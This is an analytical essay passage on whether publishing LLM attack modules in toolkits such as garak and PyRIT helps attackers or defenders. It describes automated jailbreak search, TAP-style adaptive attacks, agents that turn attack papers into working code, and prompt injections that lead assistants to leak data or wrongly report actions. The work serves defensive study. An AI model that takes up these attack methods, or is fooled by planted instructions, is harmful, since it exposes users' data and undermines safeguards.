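For handwritten jailbreaks, the forum row of the worked example is probably closer to reality than the difficult-paper row. Automated attacks are different. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites a program that kept altering prompts until one worked. The program succeeded more than 90% of the time against models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when it started from poor prompts. A forum user with a poor prompt would have had to improve it by hand. Those models are old, but the example shows that a toolkit can help an attacker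 more than a forum post does, by making the quality of the attacker's own ideas matter less.

None of these studies documents a criminal using garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo, or compares novices who had a toolkit with novices who didn't. A threat report (a company's or agency's account of real attacks) that named one of the toolkits would be direct evidence of misuse. The absence of such reports would tell us little. Litvak could recognise a tool from the code it left in malware, but a jailbreak leaves only text in the provider's logs. Outsiders rarely see those logs, and the text looks the same whether the attacker ran garak or copied one of its prompts from GitHub.

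MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, last updated in May 2026, describes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker also used publicly available tools. The case shows that attackers can combine AI with conventional attack tools, but it is not evidence about toolkits that attack language models.

### Coding agents that turn papers into modules

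A low-skilled attacker once needed somebody else to turn a paper into working code. AI agents can now do much of that work. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, built a system that reads a paper about a jailbreak and produces a module in three stages:

1. A planning agent lists the attack's steps, prompts and settings.
2. A coding agent writes the module and tests whether it runs.
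3. An auditing agent compares the code with the plan and sends back any differences for correction.

The system reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. The agents could consult the researchers' code for 22 of them but had only the paper for the other eight. The modules' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, some higher and some lower. By comparison, garak may have taken up to eleven months to add GCG, though presumably nobody was working on it for most of that time.

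*Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires even less code. It turns each attack paper into a structured set of instructions and templates, which a language model then applies to any request. Creating each set took about 33,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), roughly the length of a short novel. Across six attacks, the average success rate was 72.65%, close to the 72.86% in the original papers, but individual attacks ranged from 34 percentage points below their published rates to 37.5 above. The system prepares all the attacker's messages in advance, so it can't fully reproduce an attack that reacts to the target's answers.

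Both groups were specialists who had built the surrounding software and knew what a successful result looked like. A beginner who asked a general coding agent to implement a paper would probably do worse. But Fang and colleagues have published their code, so an attacker could start from it.

Fang and colleagues' agents ran on commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose safeguards evidently didn't stop the work. If these companies block such requests in future, attackers can use open-weight models. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the best of these were less than a year behind the leading closed models. The models Fang and colleagues used came out in late 2025, so open-weight models probably match them by now.

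Conventional software may be changing in the same way. *Advisories Are Now Exploit Specs*, published in Manufacturing Business Technology, argues that a capable model can build an exploit from a detailed advisory in under a day. It describes a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool, that attackers exploited less than ten hours after its disclosure in April 2026, although no exploit code was public. The attackers may have used AI, but skilled people could also have written an exploit that quickly.

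Agents reduce a module's uplift by helping attackers succeed without it. Suppose that in the worked example, agents let 6% of the unskilled and 55% of the middling attackers succeed using only the paper. Successes without the module then rise from 99 to 189. The module adds about 50 successes instead of 140, and fixes need to stop 21% of attacks instead of 59% to offset them. The attack is more dangerous overall, but less of the danger comes from the maintainers' decision to include it.

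This assumes that agents don't also make the module more useful. An agent can install PyRIT, choose the attacks, read the failures and try again against hundreds of targets, as Dreadnode's agent already does for testers. A beginner who would have given up on the configuration could then succeed. The module would still save the agent only about half an hour of programming per attack, if Jailbreak Foundry's results are typical. But 100 tested attacks would save it about two days, and it wouldn't waste time on papers whose methods never worked. A large, well-maintained collection may therefore stay largely useful to attackers even when a single module no longer helps them much.

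### Models with their safeguards removed

Some attackers don't need a jailbreak, because they can download a model that no longer refuses. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models whose makers had removed the safeguards, and 8,164 redistributed copies. It cites an earlier profile by Sokhansanj of 8,608 such models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Lin and colleagues, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), identified about 11,000 while studying their use in cybercrime. The totals differ partly because the studies searched in different ways.

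A fraudster who wants persuasive scam emails can run one of these models on his own computer, where no provider can log his requests or ban him. A jailbreak module for a commercial chatbot therefore adds almost nothing to what he can do.

An attacker can use a downloaded model without safeguards instead of jailbreaking a hosted one, but only if the downloaded model is good enough. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of the strongest public models and the available Chinese ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. An attacker who wants help of that quality may still need to jailbreak a leading hosted model. How much the module helps then depends on how far that model is ahead of the best one without safeguards, and the module helps less each time a stronger open-weight model comes out.

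An uncensored model also can't replace a module if the attacker wants something that only the target has. A scammer who wants a stranger's emails, for example, has to trick the stranger's email assistant with a prompt injection. The uncensored model might help him write it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. But he would still benefit from a module that had already worked against many assistants. The growth of uncensored models therefore reduces the uplift from jailbreak modules much more than from prompt injection modules.

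## How much do published modules help defenders?

A published module helps a defender only if it leads to a discovery or a fix that the defender would not have made without it. The benefit therefore depends on what the defender already has. A leading model developer has its own red team, while a bank with a chatbot may have none. Outside auditors and researchers need tests that other people can repeat.

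### What each defender gains

Model developers can usually rebuild an attack from a paper, so a module mostly saves them time. They can run the same test on every new version of a model. They can also train a filter on the prompts that worked, as Peng and colleagues did with six published jailbreaks.

Application builders have more to gain. Derczynski and colleagues observe that many security teams have no experience building or testing AI systems, and that people skilled in attacking language models are scarce. They cite interviews in which such people said they learned mainly from online communities, especially on Twitter and Discord. A small company below what Derczynski and colleagues call the "security poverty line" can't hire one of these people or spend its days reading their posts, but it can run garak's collected attacks with one command.

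Builders also need to repeat their tests, because developers change hosted models while people are using them. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used the open-source toolkit HackAgent to attack three of Anthropic's models. On the two kinds of attack that all three faced, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 8.19% against its successor, Fable 5.1. A bank that tested its chatbot on the older model and then upgraded without retesting would have missed this increase. However, Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so part of the increase may come from a stronger attacker.

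Auditors and researchers need records and comparisons. garak's log contains the model's settings, every prompt, every answer and every score, so an auditor can recheck each judgement. Comparisons are harder, since garak's maintainers say its scores aren't scientifically valid. An auditor can reasonably run one version of one probe against two chatbots and see which does worse, but can't add up the probes' scores to get an overall grade. People who want such a grade need a benchmark designed for it, such as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026).

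### Microsoft's experience with PyRIT

PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts that Microsoft's AI Red Team wrote for its own work. When Microsoft released the toolkit in February 2024, it described an exercise on one of its Copilot assistants in which the team chose a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the answers in "hours instead of weeks". Bullwinkel and colleagues later credited PyRIT with a major shift from fully manual to automation-assisted testing. Repeating an attack many times also helped the team estimate how often it would succeed.

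People still did much of the difficult work. In one operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote prompt injections by hand to find an application's internal functions, then got the application to run a script that extracted private data. They also relied on human experts to judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where automated scoring is less reliable.

This is good evidence that a toolkit saves an expert team a lot of labour. It is weaker evidence for publishing one, because Microsoft already had the scripts and would have saved the same time by keeping them private. The case for publication depends on other organisations making similar savings, and most of them have fewer experts to guide the tool.

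### Several toolkits on the same targets

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval on four language models, using about 5,000 prompts. garak's 802 jailbreak prompts succeeded against GPT-4o 55% of the time by its own count, while PyRIT's 310 succeeded 9% of the time. An engineer who ran only PyRIT would have thought GPT-4o fairly safe. All four toolkits have changed a great deal since then, but a success rate still depends on the attacks and the detector as well as the target.

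Brokman and colleagues recommended garak to large organisations with many uses for language models, because it had the broadest ready-made set of attacks. They thought PyRIT was better for expert teams that write their own tests.

More recently, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, tested PyRIT, Promptfoo, DeepTeam and Dreadnode's agent on ten open-source applications in which a language model can act, for example by sending emails or making payments. They wrote 46 scenarios, each with a rule that the application must not break. In one, a shopping assistant must not email a customer's details to a seller. The toolkit received the goal and could use only the channels open to a real attacker. It could send up to ten messages if it was talking to the assistant directly, or plant one text for the assistant to read. A separate program then checked the application's records for the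 violation, which avoids relying on each toolkit to score its own attacks.

| Toolkit | Verified successes in 138 runs | Scenarios with at least one success, out of 46 | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 (25.4%) | 15 | 120 seconds |
| Dreadnode | 35 (25.4%) | 15 | 68 seconds |
| Promptfoo | 35 (25.4%) | 14 | 133 seconds |
| DeepTeam | 29 (21.0%) | 12 | 123 seconds |
| All four together | – | 18 | – |

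The toolkits mostly found the same weaknesses. All four succeeded in the same 12 scenarios, and a team running all of them would have succeeded in only three more scenarios than a team running PyRIT or Dreadnode alone. An application builder with little time can therefore get most of the benefit from one toolkit. Running one is also cheap, since the model calls PyRIT made to write and judge its attacks cost less than two cents per run.

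None of the toolkits succeeded in the 14 scenarios for a banking assistant, a smart home and a server management tool. Zhou and colleagues warn that such a result doesn't show that an application is secure. In one run, the banking assistant selected the attacker as the recipient of a payment and asked the user to confirm it. The run counted as a failed attack because no money moved, but a bank would want to know about it.

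A few repetitions can also miss a real weakness. In one scenario, Promptfoo tried to get an office assistant to reveal a confidential memo and failed in all three runs that counted. In another run, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a case study, the assistant refused at first but then accepted the attacker's false claim to have permission and posted the memo's contents to a group chat.

The targets ran on GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, two small models from 2025, so the toolkits would probably do worse against applications built on today's best models. Zhou and colleagues compared the toolkits only with each other. An ordinary language model asked to write the attacks without a toolkit might have found many of the same weaknesses.

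### Testing agents with PyRIT

PyRIT did well in GreyZone partly because the researchers separately checked the application's records. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), PyRIT judges an agent by its written replies and can't see which tools the agent has used or what it has stored in memory. If an assistant refused to send an email but sent it anyway, PyRIT would record a refusal. If the assistant falsely claimed to have sent the email, PyRIT might record a successful attack. Checking the records would catch both errors.

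The Alliance, an industry group, rated PyRIT's coverage at over 95% for core red-teaming tasks such as sending prompts and logging answers, 80% for testing what an agent says under attack, and 40% for testing what the agent does. These are broad ratings, not measured success rates. PyRIT also handles only one target at a time, so users have to write extra code to test how several agents might mislead each other.

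The Cloud Security Alliance found PyRIT hard for beginners. Users have to choose an attack strategy, connect the toolkit to their own application, and find a model that will write attacks. A large company can pay somebody to do this, but an engineer on a small team probably can't spare the time, so PyRIT helps the teams with the fewest resources less than garak does.

### How often detectors are wrong

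The engineer also has to rely on a detector to identify which attacks worked. Brokman and colleagues checked more than a thousand answers by hand and found that detectors were wrong up to 37% of the time. One of garak's detectors missed a successful attack because the model had left out a colon.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, studied garak's detectors more closely. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models, collected about 23,000 answers, and judged each answer twice, first with garak's default detectors, most of which look for particular words or patterns, and then with a language model, Grok 4.1. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those.

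A third judge, GPT-5.2, acted as referee. It judged garak's detectors right 72% of the time and Grok right 89% of the time. It agreed with a human on 93% of a sample of 200 answers, but the human was one of the paper's authors.

The accuracy of garak's detectors varied widely between probes. They were right every time about the harmless strings that antivirus programs and spam filters recognise, but only 21% of the time about malware-writing and 2% of the time about misleading claims. Random guessing would do far better than 2%, so that detector and the referee probably used different criteria for success. An engineer who reads only the final percentage can't tell this.

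Better detection is fairly cheap. Erez and colleagues raised overall accuracy to about 82% by replacing the few worst detectors with Grok, which added 15 cents to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing all of them added $5.25 and was slightly less accurate than replacing 17, because simple pattern-matching still worked better for some attacks. These results suggest that an inclusion policy should require evidence that a new module's detector is accurate. Brokman and colleagues proposed a similar rule for regulators, who would not credit a scanner with finding a weakness if its detector often misjudged the results.

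### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Even a perfect detector can only evaluate the attacks it is given, and fixed attacks become less useful as developers learn to block them. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes an earlier case of this problem in computer security, where researchers kept testing intrusion-detection systems on datasets from the early 1990s for over a decade, although the data was obsolete within two years.

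Franco used 7,826 harmful requests to compare fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which change in response to the target. For the fixed attacks, the toolkit disguised each request in six standard ways, such as encodings and role-play, making nearly 47,000 attempts on each model. The strongest adaptive attack was Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, keeps those that come closest to working and develops them further. Franco counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judging models classified the answer as harmful.

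Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues designed an attack for each defence, with methods including automated search and reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. Their attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

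| Target | Success rate of fixed attacks | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.17% | 8.52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.04% | 5.02% |
| Spotlighting, which marks trusted text for the model | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection | 2% | 96% |

The adaptive rates in the last two rows are much higher partly because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and chose the method most likely to beat each defence, while Franco ran a standard search with a small budget against commercial models. Both found that adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones, so a defender who used only fixed attacks would have missed nearly all the danger.

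A scan can easily give a misleading result. garak's maintainers suggest about thirty prompts per probe. At Franco's rates for Opus 4.8, thirty independent fixed prompts would have a 5% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 93% for thirty requests developed with TAP. Even if the target refuses all thirty prompts, its true failure rate on prompts of that kind could be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

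Franco also tried a method in which the attacking model rewrites each request once, using ordinary persuasion, without seeing any reply. It succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 but 7.63% against Fable 5.1, close to TAP's 8.75%. A module that writes new prompts can therefore reveal nearly as much as a full search, even without feedback from the target, and it is much cheaper to run.

People are still better attackers than these programs in some cases. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of defences and tasks, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. An organisation that can afford human testers should not replace them with a toolkit.

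### Training against the public set

Publishing an attack also lets developers train their systems against it, which can improve the systems' scores more than their security. Derczynski and colleagues worried in 2024 that defenders would work to score well on known weaknesses without caring whether the improvement carried over to new ones. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* similarly says developers may increasingly set their systems to refuse prompts with the features of known jailbreaks.

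Tests of safety filters suggest that this already happens. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate filter on 1,300 public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. The filter may have learned the public prompts, but the new ones were also harder because they hid their harmful purpose in surrounding context, while most public prompts stated it openly.

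*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop, with a widely used Protect AI filter scoring perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 unfamiliar examples. This result is less convincing than it looks, because the filter was built to recognise prompt injections but the unfamiliar examples came from JBB-Behaviors, a list of plain harmful and harmless requests. Nasr and colleagues provide better evidence, since their adaptive attack got prompt injections past a Protect AI filter more than 90% of the time.

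Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK* that a model fine-tuned on carefully chosen safety data can resist a wide range of attacks without constant outside intervention. However, each model needs its own fine-tuning, which takes a lot of computing power, expertise and good data. Nasr and colleagues are less hopeful, because their adaptive attacks beat all three of the defences they tested that relied on training against known attacks. But they accept that filters help stop unsophisticated attackers. A filter trained on garak's prompts may therefore protect a chatbot from people who copy those prompts and send them unchanged, while doing little against anyone else.

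Attack generators may be more valuable to model developers than collections of prompts. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed, while generating new attacks throughout training gave real protection against attacks of that type. A toolkit with a good generator could supply such attacks to developers that can't build a generator themselves.

### Which attacks are worth including

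Old attacks are worth keeping as regression tests, which check that a fixed weakness has not come back. They are quick to run and give attackers little help against leading models. They may still work on the small or carelessly modified models that a builder with little money might use. But a long list of passed tests can be mistaken for proof of security. Maintainers could reduce this risk by reporting old attacks separately and showing when each one last worked on a current model. garak already does part of this by including outdated probes in its lowest tier.

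Adaptive attacks are more useful to defenders, and they are more useful to attackers for the same reasons. Franco's attacking models were free, uncensored and small enough to run on local hardware. They worked without guidance from a human expert, and when they succeeded, it was usually within one or two rounds of rewriting. A criminal could do this with the same toolkit. Including only the safest modules would therefore leave defenders with the least informative ones.

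How much an adaptive module helps attackers depends on what else is available. Xu and colleagues list public code for 28 of the 34 jailbreak methods in their survey, including TAP. Packaging TAP saves an attacker some effort but reveals nothing new. The survey lists no public code for Crescendo, so PyRIT and Promptfoo probably helped both attackers and defenders more by including it.

Nasr and colleagues faced a similar decision about whether to publish their own attacks. They acknowledged that people could misuse the attacks but argued that silence would be more dangerous, because organisations would keep relying on defences that only appear to work. Their results strongly support this concern about defences, but they didn't measure how much publication would help attackers.

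### Fixes that followed from testing

The best-documented fixes came from private testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe "break-fix cycles" for Microsoft's Phi-3 models, in which the company repeatedly attacked the models and corrected the weaknesses it found. They also report that one product team replaced an outdated video-processing component after the red team showed that an attacker could use it to reach internal systems. A conventional test could also have found this ordinary software flaw. OpenAI made its newer model far more resistant to a new attack it had discovered with GPT-Red, which the public can't use.

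None of these accounts connects a fix to the inclusion of an attack in a public toolkit. Metasploit offers a clearer case, since Microsoft released a Windows patch early after Moore published an exploit. Such a connection would be harder to see for language models, because a developer may train a new version against thousands of attacks at once and has little reason to say where each came from. Application builders have even less reason to publicise their fixes. If a bank ran garak, found that its chatbot would reveal customers' details and cut off the chatbot's access to them, probably nobody outside the bank would hear about it.
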